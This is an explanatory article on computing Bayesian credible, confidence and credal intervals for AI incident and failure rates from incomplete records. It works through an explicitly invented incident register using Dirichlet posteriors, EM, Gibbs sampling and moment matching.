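# Dirichlet posteriors from incomplete incident records and how far their bounds support AI failure rates

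## What does a Bayesian interval around a failure rate claim?

Each record in an AI incident database describes one event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the crowdsourced AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them on October 13, 2025. An incident record has fields such as the kind of system and the severity of the harm, and some fields may be blank.

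To estimate a probability from records like these, a Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution, which spreads belief over the possible values before looking at the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a posterior distribution. The analyst can then read off a credible interval, a range that holds a stated share of the posterior belief, commonly 95%. Bayesian networks extend the method to many variables at once. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) lists first among their advantages that they readily handle incomplete data.

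The method is well suited to incident databases in some ways, but an interval describes uncertainty about one particular quantity. The quantity that incident records can supply is usually not the one people mean when they ask how often AI systems fail.

### Three quantities with different denominators

The running example is an invented register of 100 incident records. The severity field is "severe" in 12 records, "not severe" in 48, and blank in the other 40. If we leave out the blank records for now, 12 of the remaining 60, or 20%, are severe.

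Now suppose that every incident in the register came from one chatbot service, which held ten million conversations over the year. The chatbot failed in 5,000 of them, and 250 of those failures did severe harm. An outsider with only the register would not know these numbers. Someone who did could work out three quantities:

| Quantity | Numerator | Denominator | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded share | 12 severe records | 60 records with a severity entry | 20% |
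| Probability of severe harm given a failure | 250 severe failures | 5,000 failures | 5% |
| Failure rate | 5,000 failures | 10 million conversations | 0.05% |

The recorded share is four times the probability of severe harm given a failure because, in this example, severe failures were nearly five times as likely as milder ones to be recorded with their severity filled in (12 of 250, against 48 of 4,750). Different reporting habits would have led to a different recorded share for the same chatbot.

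Multiplying the failure rate by the probability of severe harm given a failure gives 25 severe harms per million conversations, a figure a regulator or an insurer could use. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) splits risk the same way and stresses that the probability of failure needs to be measured separately from the probability of harm given a failure. To measure the probability of failure, it recommends tests with known error rates, or production logs that include near misses, which are failures that someone caught before they took effect. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses, while healthcare AI and content moderation have less standardised ones. According to the paper, private audit data from the organisations that deploy the systems is the most direct source of the missing denominators.

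The denominator of a failure rate is exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. When exposure is known, the expected number of failures is easy to calculate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of queries by the failure probability. The paper also shows that the result depends heavily on how failure is defined. Its experiment covered 90 prompts, with 9,000 generations per model, and used three nested definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus non-refusals, and both of those plus gibberish. Gemma, Google's open-weight model, had a non-refusal rate of 14.14%. At that rate, a million queries like the test prompts would produce about 141,000 non-refusals, which count as failures under the second and third definitions but not the first.

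Outside a test, exposure is often unknown. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* gives the example of deepfakes, where the denominator could be the number of synthetic files, the number of people who saw them or the number of settings in which one could do damage. No registry counts any of these, so a rise in recorded deepfake incidents could reflect more harm, better detection or more press attention. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses exposure proxies, stand-in denominators specific to each domain, and the resulting rates can be no more reliable than the proxies.

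### Networks and probability tables

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles. Each node is a variable, and an arrow runs from a parent to a child. Every variable has a conditional probability table, with one row for each combination of its parents' values, and the entries in a row add up to one. The probability of a complete record is the product of one entry from each table:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

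The smallest useful network for the register has two variables, the type of system and the severity of the harm, with an arrow from type to severity. Type is either "physical" (a vehicle, a robot) or "software only". The table for type has one row, because type has no parents. The table for severity has two rows, one for each type. Missing arrows also encode assumptions. If the analyst added the language of the press coverage as a third variable and drew no arrow between it and severity, the network would treat language and severity as unrelated among systems of a given type.

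Take one row of the severity table and call its unknown probability of severe harm θ. If the row has h severe records and t others, and the records are independent given θ, the probability of seeing them is

θʰ (1 − θ)ᵗ

A convenient prior is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ for two positive numbers a and b. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data. The exponents add, and the product is proportional to

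θᵃ⁺ʰ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ᵗ⁻¹

which is again a Beta distribution, Beta(a + h, b + t). The whole update therefore consists of adding counts. The prior numbers a and b behave like records that the analyst had already seen, and a = b = 1 gives the uniform prior, under which every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start.

With more than two categories, say five levels of severity, the Dirichlet distribution takes the place of the Beta. It is a distribution over a set of probabilities that sum to one, with one positive parameter αₖ for each category, and its density is proportional to the product of the terms θₖ raised to the power αₖ − 1. After Nₖ records in each category k, the posterior is the Dirichlet with parameters αₖ + Nₖ. Write A for the sum of these updated parameters. The posterior mean and variance of each probability are then

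mean μₖ = (αₖ + Nₖ) / A

variance = μₖ (1 − μₖ) / (A + 1)

Each record adds one to A, so the standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records in the row.

Heckerman shows that an analyst may update each row from that row's counts alone if the data are complete, with no blanks, and the prior has parameter independence. Parameter independence, which he credits to Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen (1990), means that before any data come in, beliefs about one row are independent of beliefs about every other row. Heckerman and Geiger (2013), in *Learning Bayesian Networks*, concede that researchers make this kind of assumption mostly for computational convenience, though they find it reasonable in many domains. *A Characterization of the Dirichlet Distribution with Application to Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013) proves that the prior must be Dirichlet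 if the independence assumptions hold and two networks encoding the same independences count as the same hypothesis.

Parameter independence is a strong assumption about incidents. It implies that learning that delivery robots often cause severe harm would not change the estimate for warehouse robots. Hooper (2012), in *Dependent Dirichlet Priors and Optimal Linear Estimators for Belief Net Parameters*, objects that rows for similar conditions often have similar probabilities. He constructs a prior in which each row still has a Dirichlet distribution but the rows are correlated, so that records in similar rows inform the estimate for a sparse one. The posterior then no longer has a tractable formula, so Hooper uses the best estimator among weighted averages of the row proportions and prior means. The gain can be large when a table has many rows and few records, as an incident register does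 once the analyst adds parents. Ten types of system in eight sectors already make 80 rows, more than the 60 filled records in the example. A row with no records keeps its prior, and under a uniform prior its 95% interval runs from 0.025 to 0.975.

### The posterior for the filled records

If we treat the 60 filled records as if they were all the data, a uniform prior with 12 severe and 48 other records gives the posterior Beta(13, 49). Its mean is 13/62, or 0.21, slightly above the raw 0.20 because the prior pulls the estimate toward one half. The variance is 0.21 × 0.79 / 63, about 0.0026, so the standard deviation is 0.05. The 95% credible interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.32.

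The two-variable network gives nearly the same answer by a longer route. Suppose that 20 of the 60 records concern physical systems, 8 of them severe, and 40 concern software, 4 of them severe. Each row then has its own posterior:

| Row | Severe / not severe | Posterior | Mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 8 / 12 | Beta(9, 13) | 0.41 | 0.22 to 0.62 |
| Software only | 4 / 36 | Beta(5, 37) | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.23 |

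The share of physical systems has a Beta(21, 41) posterior with mean 0.34. Weighting the row means by the share of each type gives an overall severe share of 0.34 × 0.41 + 0.66 × 0.12, or about 0.22.

An interval for this combined figure has to include the uncertainty in all three table rows. Van Allen, Greiner and Hooper (2013) show how to do this for any query to a network in *Bayesian Error-Bars for Belief Net Inference*. They treat the query's answer as a function of the table entries, approximate it as linear near the posterior means, and add up each row's variance weighted by the square of the answer's sensitivity to that row. They also prove that the distribution of the answer approaches a normal distribution as the counts grow. Applied here, their method gives a standard deviation of 0.05 and an interval of 0.12 to 0.32. This agrees with the one-variable calculation, which is reassuring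 but expected, since both use the same 60 records.

The interval from 0.12 to 0.32 has a 95% probability of containing the severe share of some population of incidents, given the uniform prior and given that the 60 records are a random sample from that population. The calculation assumes the random sampling. Heckerman and Geiger list this assumption first, and nothing in the counts can confirm it.

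The independence of the records is also doubtful. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 child-related AI incidents, warns that one platform or product can generate many incidents and that repositories may record related events separately. If the 60 filled records were 20 events entered three times each, counting each event once would give 4 severe and 16 not severe, and the interval would widen to about 0.08 to 0.42. Incident data probably lie somewhere between full independence and this level of duplication.

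The calculation doesn't use the number of conversations, so the posterior would be Beta(13, 49) whether the service had held ten thousand conversations or ten billion. An interval around a recorded share can be sound and still give no information about the failure rate.

### When n uses produce no failures

The purest case of an interval around a failure rate comes from a log of use in which nothing went wrong. Let p be the failure rate per use, and suppose that n independent uses produced no failure. The probability of such a clean log is (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

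(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Doctors know the 3/n bound as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and gave it for samples above 30. The Bayesian version is almost identical. A uniform prior and n uses without failure give the posterior Beta(1, n + 1), 95% of which lies below roughly 3/(n + 1).

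*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), from the research lab of the security firm APIsec, applies the rule to safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 harmful prompts, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the bound falls to 0.14%. These bounds are useful but much weaker than "no harmful outputs observed" sounds. A model with a true harm rate of one in a thousand would give no harmful answers on the 520-prompt test 59% of the time.

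When there are no failures, the uniform-prior bound agrees with the rule of three, but other priors can give very different bounds. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent for X-rays that 167 patients received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. Other priors that statisticians regard as uninformative give smaller upper bounds from the same data, and within the family the paper examines, the bound can come arbitrarily close to zero. A prior centred on the old agent's risk gives an upper bound of 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that no prior is really uninformative here, and that the analyst should state what is known and report the whole posterior.

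They also show how a cautious bound can mislead when it is used in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter Casey tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives in the same screening programme. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives a probability of 0.018 that she had the disorder, while using the posterior mean, from a prior they had formed in consultation with medical experts, gives 0.053. The bound is conservative about the test because it assumes a high false-positive rate, but that assumption makes the disorder look about a third as likely as it does with the posterior mean.

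The bound 3/n assumes that each of the n uses is an independent chance to fail. Kaur quantifies the effect of clustering, which breaks this assumption. Benchmark writers often generate prompts from templates, and answers to prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one. A set of 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 150 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur regards this shortcut as a first approximation and recommends modeling the correlation itself. In the extreme case, where a single software flaw determines the outcome of every use, a million uses without a failure amount to one trial, and the bound is 95%.

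An interval may also be for a different unit from the one users receive. Kaur cites the model card of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reports a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts. That gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so a reader cannot calculate the rate per response.

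An analyst cannot apply the rule of three to an incident register, because the register does not give n. Even if it has no record of some kind of failure, the true count may not be zero, since failures can go unnoticed or unreported. Drug regulators have long faced the same problem with side effects known only from reports made after a drug went on sale. Regulatory guidance has companies estimate the frequency of such a side effect by applying the rule of three to the number of patients in the trials. The guidance explicitly advises against using reporting rates from spontaneous reports, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, even though the trial-based figure can overstate how common the side effect is.

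### Credible, confidence and credal intervals

The interval from 0.12 to 0.32 is a credible interval, which means there is a 95% probability that the share lies inside it, given the prior, the model and the data.

A confidence interval supports a different claim from a Bayesian interval. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definition, under which a procedure yields 95% confidence intervals if, over repeated samples, 95% of the intervals it generates contain the true value, whatever that value is. The 95% describes the procedure, not the one interval that an analyst has computed. The paper's simplest example takes two independent measurements from a continuous population. If the first is larger than the second, the procedure reports the entire number line as the interval for the mean; otherwise it reports an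 empty interval. Half of all such intervals contain the true mean, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure, yet anyone who looks at a particular result knows whether it contains the mean. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that misreading is common even among people with long experience and a substantial education.

In simple cases, confidence and credible intervals nearly coincide. For 12 severe records out of 60, the standard exact confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.32, and the credible interval from about 0.12 to 0.32. They agree here because the sample is complete, the model is simple and the prior is flat. Blank fields make the sample incomplete, and then a method's frequency coverage, which is how often its 95% credible intervals contain the true value, may no longer be close to 95%.

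A credal interval comes from using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes this set, called the credal set, as a committee in which each probability function represents one member's opinion. The lowest and highest probabilities that the set gives an event are its lower and upper envelope, and the credal interval is the range between them. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) applies the idea to Bayesian networks by replacing single distributions with convex sets. To update such a set, the analyst applies Bayes' rule to its corner points and takes the convex hull of the results.

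Suppose the register's committee holds every Beta prior worth two imaginary records, from one in which both are almost certainly severe to one in which almost certainly neither is. After the 60 filled records, the committee's probabilities that the next record is severe range from 12/62 to 14/62, or 0.19 to 0.23. This credal interval is much narrower than the credible interval because it shows only how far the answer moves with the choice of prior, while the credible interval shows how uncertain one analyst remains about the share. The credal interval has no probability level such as 95%, and it doesn't rank the values inside it by probability. Its width depends on what the committee disagrees about. Here the disagreement is only over two imaginary records, but a committee that disagreed about why 40 severity fields are blank would give a far wider range.

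### Blank fields and unreported incidents

The posterior Beta(13, 49) leaves out the 40 records with no severity entry. Because these records exist, the analyst can count them and read their other fields, such as the type of system. Leaving them out does not distort the estimated share of severe incidents if severe incidents are as likely as others to have a blank severity field. But the estimate can be badly wrong if, for example, companies in litigation keep the worst details out of the press.

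A category can also contain missing information. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate incidents from the AI Incident Database on 13 kinds of harm. For each kind, the "Negligible" rating includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind, so a column of ratings may have no blanks even though information is missing.

An unreported incident is an event that never became a database record. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path into a public database as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm and recognise it as an AI failure. A record has to survive and reach a person who reports it. The report then has to be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. The reporting probability for a given kind of incident is the chance that it passes every stage. Databases that rely on media coverage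 miss incidents the media don't cover, a limitation *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges in its own sample of 1,901 incidents.

Unreported incidents have no rows in the register, so they can't be counted the way blank entries can. The invented register would have the same 100 rows and 40 missing severities whether 150 incidents had happened or 150,000. Even if investigators filled in all 40 severities, they still wouldn't know how many incidents had happened.

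## How is the posterior computed when fields are blank?

The 40 records that the posterior Beta(13, 49) leaves out still carry some information in their other fields. Suppose one of those fields is the reporter, the source through which the incident reached the register. The press supplied 40 of the 100 records, and the companies that run the systems supplied 60:

| Reporter | Severe | Not severe | Blank | Total |
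|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| Company | 4 | 36 | 20 | 60 |

The filled counts happen to be the same as in the earlier split by type of system.

Half of the press records lack a severity, compared with a third of the company records. Press records make up 40% of the register but only a third of the records with a severity. They are also more often severe, so an analyst who drops incomplete records will underestimate the overall share of severe incidents.

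A network with an arrow from reporter to severity can correct for this. It has three unknown probabilities: φ, the chance that a record comes from the press; θ₁, the chance that a press record is severe; and θ₂, the chance that a company record is severe. The overall severe share is φθ₁ + (1 − φ)θ₂. The correction works only if, among records from the same type of reporter, severe incidents are as likely as others to have a blank severity. All the calculations below assume this.

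### When a blank changes nothing

The probability of an incomplete record is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete records it could be. For a press record with a blank severity, the sum is

φθ₁ + φ(1 − θ₁) = φ

When a press record's severity field is blank, the severity probability cancels out, so the record counts toward φ, the share of press records, but does not affect the estimate of θ₁. With uniform priors, the posterior is still a product of three Beta distributions: Beta(41, 61) for φ, Beta(9, 13) for θ₁ and Beta(5, 37) for θ₂.

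We can reach the same result by considering both ways of completing the record. The posterior mean of θ₁ is 9/22 before the analyst sees the record, so the missing severity is "severe" with probability 9/22 and "not severe" with probability 13/22. The first value would move the posterior to Beta(10, 13), and the second would move it to Beta(9, 14). The average of those two distributions, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly Beta(9, 13), the distribution the analyst started with.

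The overall severe share then has a posterior mean of 0.24 and a 95% credible interval of about 0.14 to 0.35. The raw proportions give 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22, and the uniform priors raise the mean slightly. This calculation needs no approximation, so analysts can use it to check the algorithms below, which they need when other fields are missing too.

### One record with an unknown reporter

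Now add a record numbered 101. Its severity is "severe" and its reporter field is blank. It could be a severe press record or a severe company record, so its probability is

φθ₁ + (1 − φ)θ₂

Nothing cancels this time. Bayes' rule multiplies the old posterior by this sum, and the result is a sum of two terms. In one term the record has joined the severe press count, and in the other it has joined the severe company count. Each term is a product of Beta distributions, and its weight is proportional to the probability of that explanation under the old posterior:

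press: 41/102 × 9/22 = 0.164

company: 61/102 × 5/42 = 0.071

Dividing each by their total, 0.236, gives weights of 0.70 for press and 0.30 for company. The posterior for the press row is now a mixture:

0.70 × Beta(10, 13) + 0.30 × Beta(9, 13)

The posterior for the company row is the mixture 0.70 × Beta(5, 37) + 0.30 × Beta(6, 37). Company records outnumber press records, but the press is the more likely source because a much larger share of its records are severe.

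In Heckerman's general formula, the posterior for a variable's table rows is a mixture of Dirichlet distributions unless the record shows both the variable and all its parents. A blank severity is the special case in which the mixture reduces to a single Dirichlet distribution.

Record 101 also makes the two rows' severity probabilities negatively correlated, because it adds to either the press count or the company count, but not both. With one such record the correlation is only about −0.02, but it strengthens as ambiguous records accumulate. Updating each row from its own counts is therefore no longer exact, as it was for complete data.

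A second severe record with an unknown reporter splits each of the two components again, giving four combinations. The weights total 0.50 for both records coming from the press, 0.40 for one from each source and 0.10 for both coming from companies. Forty severe records with unknown reporters would have 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. Only the counts matter in this small network, so the analyst can merge these into 41 distinct components, one for each possible number of press records. Merging helps less in a larger network, where records lack different fields and one missing value can affect several tables. A record missing both a ten-category field and a five-level severity has 50 possible completions, and 20 such records have about 10³⁴ combinations.

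Heckerman concludes that exact computation is intractable for any interesting model. *Online and Distributed Bayesian Moment Matching for Parameter Learning in Sum-Product Networks* (Rashwan, Zhao and Poupart, 2016) reaches the same conclusion for sum-product networks, which are graphs of additions and multiplications that compute probabilities. The sum nodes in these networks behave like variables whose values are missing from every record. In the worst case, the number of Dirichlets in the posterior mixture is exponential in the number of sum nodes after the first record, and it then grows exponentially with the number of records. *Linear Time Computation of Moments in Sum-Product Networks* (2017) also derives a mixture of Dirichlets from a single observation.

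### Expectation-maximization

One way to avoid the mixture is to find only the posterior's highest point. The standard algorithm for this is expectation-maximization (EM). Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) named it and gave its general theory in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, though they note that others had proposed it many times for special cases. EM alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current parameter values to compute the expected counts in the missing cells. The maximization step then re-estimates the parameters as if those counts had been observed.

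For the press records, the expectation step divides the 20 blanks in proportion to the current estimate of θ₁. The maximization step divides the expected number of severe records by 40:

new θ₁ = (8 + 20 × old θ₁) / 40

Starting from 0.5, the expected number of severe records is 8 + 10 = 18, so the first new estimate is 18/40, or 0.45. The next steps go as follows:

| Step | Expected severe records | New estimate | Distance from 0.4 |
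|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.425 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 0.4125 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 16.25 | 0.40625 | 0.00625 |

The estimate approaches 0.4, the only value the formula leaves unchanged, which is also the severe share among the filled press records (8/20). The error halves at each step because half of the press severity fields are blank, and the algorithm fills in those blanks using the old estimate. Only a third of the company severity fields are blank, so the error in the company estimate falls to a third at each step, and the estimate approaches its limit of 0.1 faster.

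With φ estimated at 40/100, the overall severe share is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22, compared with 0.20 from the filled records alone. The difference comes entirely from using the reporter field to give press records their correct weight.

Dempster and colleagues show that this link between missing data and speed is general. Near the solution, each EM step multiplies the error by a ratio that reflects the fraction of information lost to incompleteness. Their opening example has 197 animals in four categories. The genetic model splits the largest category in two, but the data give only its total. Starting from 0.5, EM's first three estimates are 0.608, 0.624 and 0.6265, and after eight steps it is within 0.00000002 of the answer. The error ratio settles at 0.133, so EM converges much faster here than on the press records.

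EM's expectation step splits record 101 between the press and companies. When EM converges, the press gets about 0.73 of a severe record. This differs slightly from the mixture weight of 0.70 because EM uses a single best value for each probability, while the mixture weight averages over each probability's posterior.

Each EM step raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can stop at a local peak that isn't the highest. It can also stop on a flat ridge, where many parameter values fit the data equally well. Suppose a regulator contributed 15 records, all with the severity blank. The update for the regulator's severe share would be 15θ/15 = θ, so EM would stop immediately at the analyst's starting value. A result of 0.5 would look like an estimate even though no evidence supported it. Running EM again from a different starting value would reveal the problem, because it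 would return that value instead.

Even when correct, an EM solution is only a point estimate. The estimate for the press would be 0.4 whether 8 of 20 records were severe or 800 of 2,000. With a prior, EM can find the peak of the posterior, but the peak's location depends on the scale used for the probability. With a uniform prior and 8 severe records out of 20, the density of θ₁ peaks at 0.40, while on the log-odds scale, which Heckerman prefers, the peak is at 9/22, or 0.41. An interval requires a further calculation of how quickly the posterior falls away from the peak.

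### Data augmentation

Data augmentation gives the interval directly. Scutari (2019), in *Bayesian Network Models for Incomplete and Dynamic Data*, credits the method to Tanner and Wong (1987). It resembles EM, but where EM computes an expected value it makes a random draw. It is a form of Gibbs sampling, in which a computer redraws each unknown in turn, given the current values of all the others. For the 101 records, the algorithm is:

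1. Choose any starting values for φ, θ₁ and θ₂.
2. Imputation step: draw a value for every blank field. A blank press severity becomes "severe" with probability θ₁ and a blank company severity with probability θ₂. Record 101 becomes a press record with probability φθ₁ / (φθ₁ + (1 − φ)θ₂).
3. Parameter step: count the completed records, and draw new values of φ, θ₁ and θ₂ from the Beta posteriors that those counts give.
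4. Store the overall share φθ₁ + (1 − φ)θ₂ and return to step 2.

If we leave out record 101 and start a pass with θ₁ = 0.5, the 20 draws for the blank press severities might give 11 severe and 9 not severe. The completed press row would then have 19 severe records and 21 others, so the posterior would be Beta(20, 22), and a draw from it might be 0.44. The next pass would use θ₁ = 0.44 to redraw the 20 severities, perhaps giving 8 severe.

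Each completed register corresponds to one component of the exact mixture. The algorithm visits the components at random, in proportion to their weights in the long run, so it doesn't have to list the trillion combinations, most of which have almost no weight.

To get a 95% interval, the analyst sorts the stored overall shares and cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5%. With 10,000 stored values, the limits are roughly the 250th and the 9,750th. For the original 100 records, they would converge to about 0.14 and 0.35, which match the exact answer. The draws of θ₁ would likewise follow Beta(9, 13). Because the imputed values change from pass to pass, the interval is no narrower than 20 filled records justify, even though each completed register has 40 press severities.

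An analyst can use the same draws to answer other questions. For example, the fraction of passes in which θ₁ exceeds 2θ₂ estimates the probability that press records are severe more than twice as often as company records. This estimate accounts for any correlation between the rows, since each pass draws both from the same completed register.

Heckerman describes a variant that skips the parameter draw and redraws one missing value at a time, given the rest of the completed register. If 9 of the other 19 blank press severities are currently filled in as "severe", the chance that the one being redrawn is severe is (1 + 8 + 9) / (2 + 20 + 19), or 0.44. After each full round, the analyst computes the Beta posterior for the completed register. The average of these posteriors over many rounds approximates the true posterior.

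### What convergence problems look like

Each pass starts from the results of the last one, so successive draws are correlated. For a row with f filled severities, m blank ones and a uniform prior, the correlation between one draw of the severe share and the next is m / (m + f + 2). For the press row, this is 20/42, or 0.48. At that correlation, 10,000 draws estimate the mean about as well as 3,500 independent draws would, which is more than enough.

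Now suppose that the press row had the same 20 filled severities but 380 blank ones. The correlation would rise to 0.95, and 10,000 draws would be equivalent to only about 280 independent ones. A plot of the draws in order would drift slowly up and down, whereas one from a sampler that mixes well looks like noise. The effect of the starting value would take about 80 passes to fall to 1% of its original size, compared with about six for the actual register. The sampler and EM are both slow in this case because the imputed values mostly reproduce the current estimate.

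Analysts usually discard the early draws, called burn-in. Shpak (2023), in *Structure Learning and Parameter Estimation for Graphical Models via Penalized Maximum Likelihood*, reports that experts disagree about how much to discard. Gelman and Shirley (2012) drop the first half of each sequence, while Geyer (2011) considers burn-in unnecessary and finds a good starting point by other means. Some analysts also keep only every tenth or hundredth draw, which makes the stored draws less correlated but cannot add information to a run that was too short.

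A chain of draws can also look stable when it is stuck. This can happen with the regulator's 15 records that lack severities if the regulator's severe share has the prior Beta(0.01, 0.01), which analysts sometimes choose hoping to add as little information as possible. Once all 15 imputed values happen to be severe, the next draw of the share will be almost exactly 1, and the next 15 imputed values will almost certainly be severe too. The chain can stay near 1 for hundreds of passes before it jumps to near 0 and stays there. Ten thousand passes would give only about as much information as seven independent draws. An analyst who saw only the first few hundred passes would probably conclude that nearly all the regulator's incidents were severe.

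The natural check is to run several chains from widely separated starting values. If one chain stays near 0 and another near 1, neither has explored the whole posterior. Agreement between chains is reassuring but doesn't prove that they have found every region. With the uniform prior, the regulator's chains mix, and their draws spread over nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. That spread is correct for a row without data, and it represents the uncertainty better than the arbitrary point from EM.

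Fields that are blank in every record raise another difficulty. If the register never named a reporter, but the analyst still included "reporter" as a variable with two values that influenced several other fields, the records wouldn't determine which value meant "press". The posterior would have two mirror-image peaks, one for each labelling. If a chain switched between them halfway through, its averages would mix the press and company rates and describe neither. The overall severe share would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

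Data augmentation is exact only in the limit of infinitely many draws. Shpak warns that in complex models a sample of reasonable size can give drastically inaccurate results, and that success depends heavily on understanding the model's structure and on experimentation. These problems are easy to avoid for a register of 100 records and two fields. With dozens of fields, the computation can become slow, so researchers have developed approximations that require no sampling.

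### Moment matching

Moment matching forces the posterior to keep the simple Dirichlet form. The analyst processes one record at a time. When an incomplete record turns the posterior into a mixture, the analyst replaces the mixture with a single product of Dirichlets, one for each table row, before moving on to the next record. This keeps the number of components from growing as records are added.

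Each replacement has the same mean and, as far as possible, the same spread as the mixture it stands for. Rashwan and colleagues give the formula. Let M₁ be the mean of a probability under the mixture and M₂ the mean of its square. The matching parameter is

α = M₁ × (M₁ − M₂) / (M₂ − M₁²)

For example, after record 101 the press row is the mixture 0.70 × Beta(10, 13) + 0.30 × Beta(9, 13), which has M₁ = 0.4270 and M₂ = 0.1928. The formula gives 9.56 for "severe" and 12.83 for "not severe", so Beta(9.56, 12.83) replaces the mixture. Before this record, the row was Beta(9, 13).

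The parameters of the original Beta add up to 22, and those of the replacement to 22.39. Counting the new record as 0.70 of a press record, to match its 70% chance of belonging there, would give 22.70. That would be slightly too confident, because it ignores the uncertainty about where the record belongs. The company row changes from Beta(5, 37) to about Beta(5.12, 35.77). Its total falls from 42 to about 40.89, so the record makes the analyst less certain of the company rate. This happens because a fifth severe company record would be surprising, and there is now a 30% chance that one exists.

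A Dirichlet with more than two categories has too few parameters to match every mean and variance. In *Uncertain Bayesian Networks*, Hougen, Kaplan and colleagues (2022) match all the means exactly and choose the sum of the parameters that fits the variances as closely as possible.

Moment matching discards the dependence between table rows. The exact posterior reflects the fact that a severe record credited to the press cannot also belong to a company, but a product of separate Dirichlets cannot represent this. Within a row, the approximation keeps the negative correlation between categories that arises because their probabilities must sum to one.

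Hougen and colleagues explain why the discarded part matters more in some networks than in others. Suppose a hidden variable has two children and the records show only the children. An estimate of how the first child depends on its parent suggests which value the parent had, and this affects the estimate for the second child. The more often the parent is missing, the more strongly the two children's tables depend on each other. Moment matching treats the tables as independent, so it can understate the uncertainty in an answer that uses both. An incident register would have this structure if, for example, the underlying cause of a failure influenced both the severity and the speed of detection but was rarely recorded.

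Approximating after every record saves time, but small errors can accumulate, and the result may depend slightly on the order of the records. Rashwan and colleagues calculate the moments without listing the mixture components, in time that grows with the square of the network's size, or linearly when the network is a tree.

### EM with a Fisher-information covariance

The other approximation starts from the EM solution and adds the measure of uncertainty that EM leaves out. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish one parameter value from nearby ones. More information means a narrower peak in the likelihood and a smaller variance for the parameter. With many records, the posterior is close to a normal distribution whose covariance matrix is the inverse of the information matrix.

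Each record with a filled severity adds 1 / (θ(1 − θ)) to the information about θ, its row's severe share, and a record with a blank severity adds nothing. At the press estimate of 0.4, each filled record adds 4.17, so the 20 filled records add 83.3. The variance is the inverse of that total, 0.012, which gives a standard deviation of 0.11. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard deviations gives an interval of 0.19 to 0.61, very close to the 0.22 to 0.62 from the exact posterior, Beta(9, 13).

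The fit is poorer in the company row. With 40 filled records and an estimate of 0.1, the normal interval runs from 0.01 to 0.19, while the exact one runs from 0.04 to 0.23. They differ because a normal distribution is symmetric, while the true posterior for a small probability is skewed to the right. With one severe record among 20, the normal interval's lower limit would fall below zero. For rare kinds of harm, which are often of most interest, the analyst would do better to fit a Beta distribution with the same mean and variance.

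To combine the rows, the analyst can reuse the linear approximation of Van Allen and colleagues. It gives the overall share a standard deviation of 0.054 and an interval of 0.11 to 0.33 around the EM estimate of 0.22. The exact interval, 0.14 to 0.35, is slightly higher because of the uniform priors. Hougen and colleagues do include a prior term in their information matrix, and in the press row it has the same weight as two extra records.

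This method keeps dependencies between rows, which moment matching does not. For record 101, a small increase in either severity probability makes the record more probable, so the record supports the two jointly and can't be used to distinguish them. This creates an entry in the information matrix linking θ₁ to θ₂, and inverting the matrix turns it into a negative covariance. The resulting summary contains every pairwise covariance but doesn't capture skewness or a second peak.

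Analysts can compute the information from the recorded values. They can also use what Hougen and colleagues call EM-Fisher, which averages the information over all the values those observed fields could have taken under the fitted model. The average is more stable when records are few, but it takes longer to compute because there may be many possible values.

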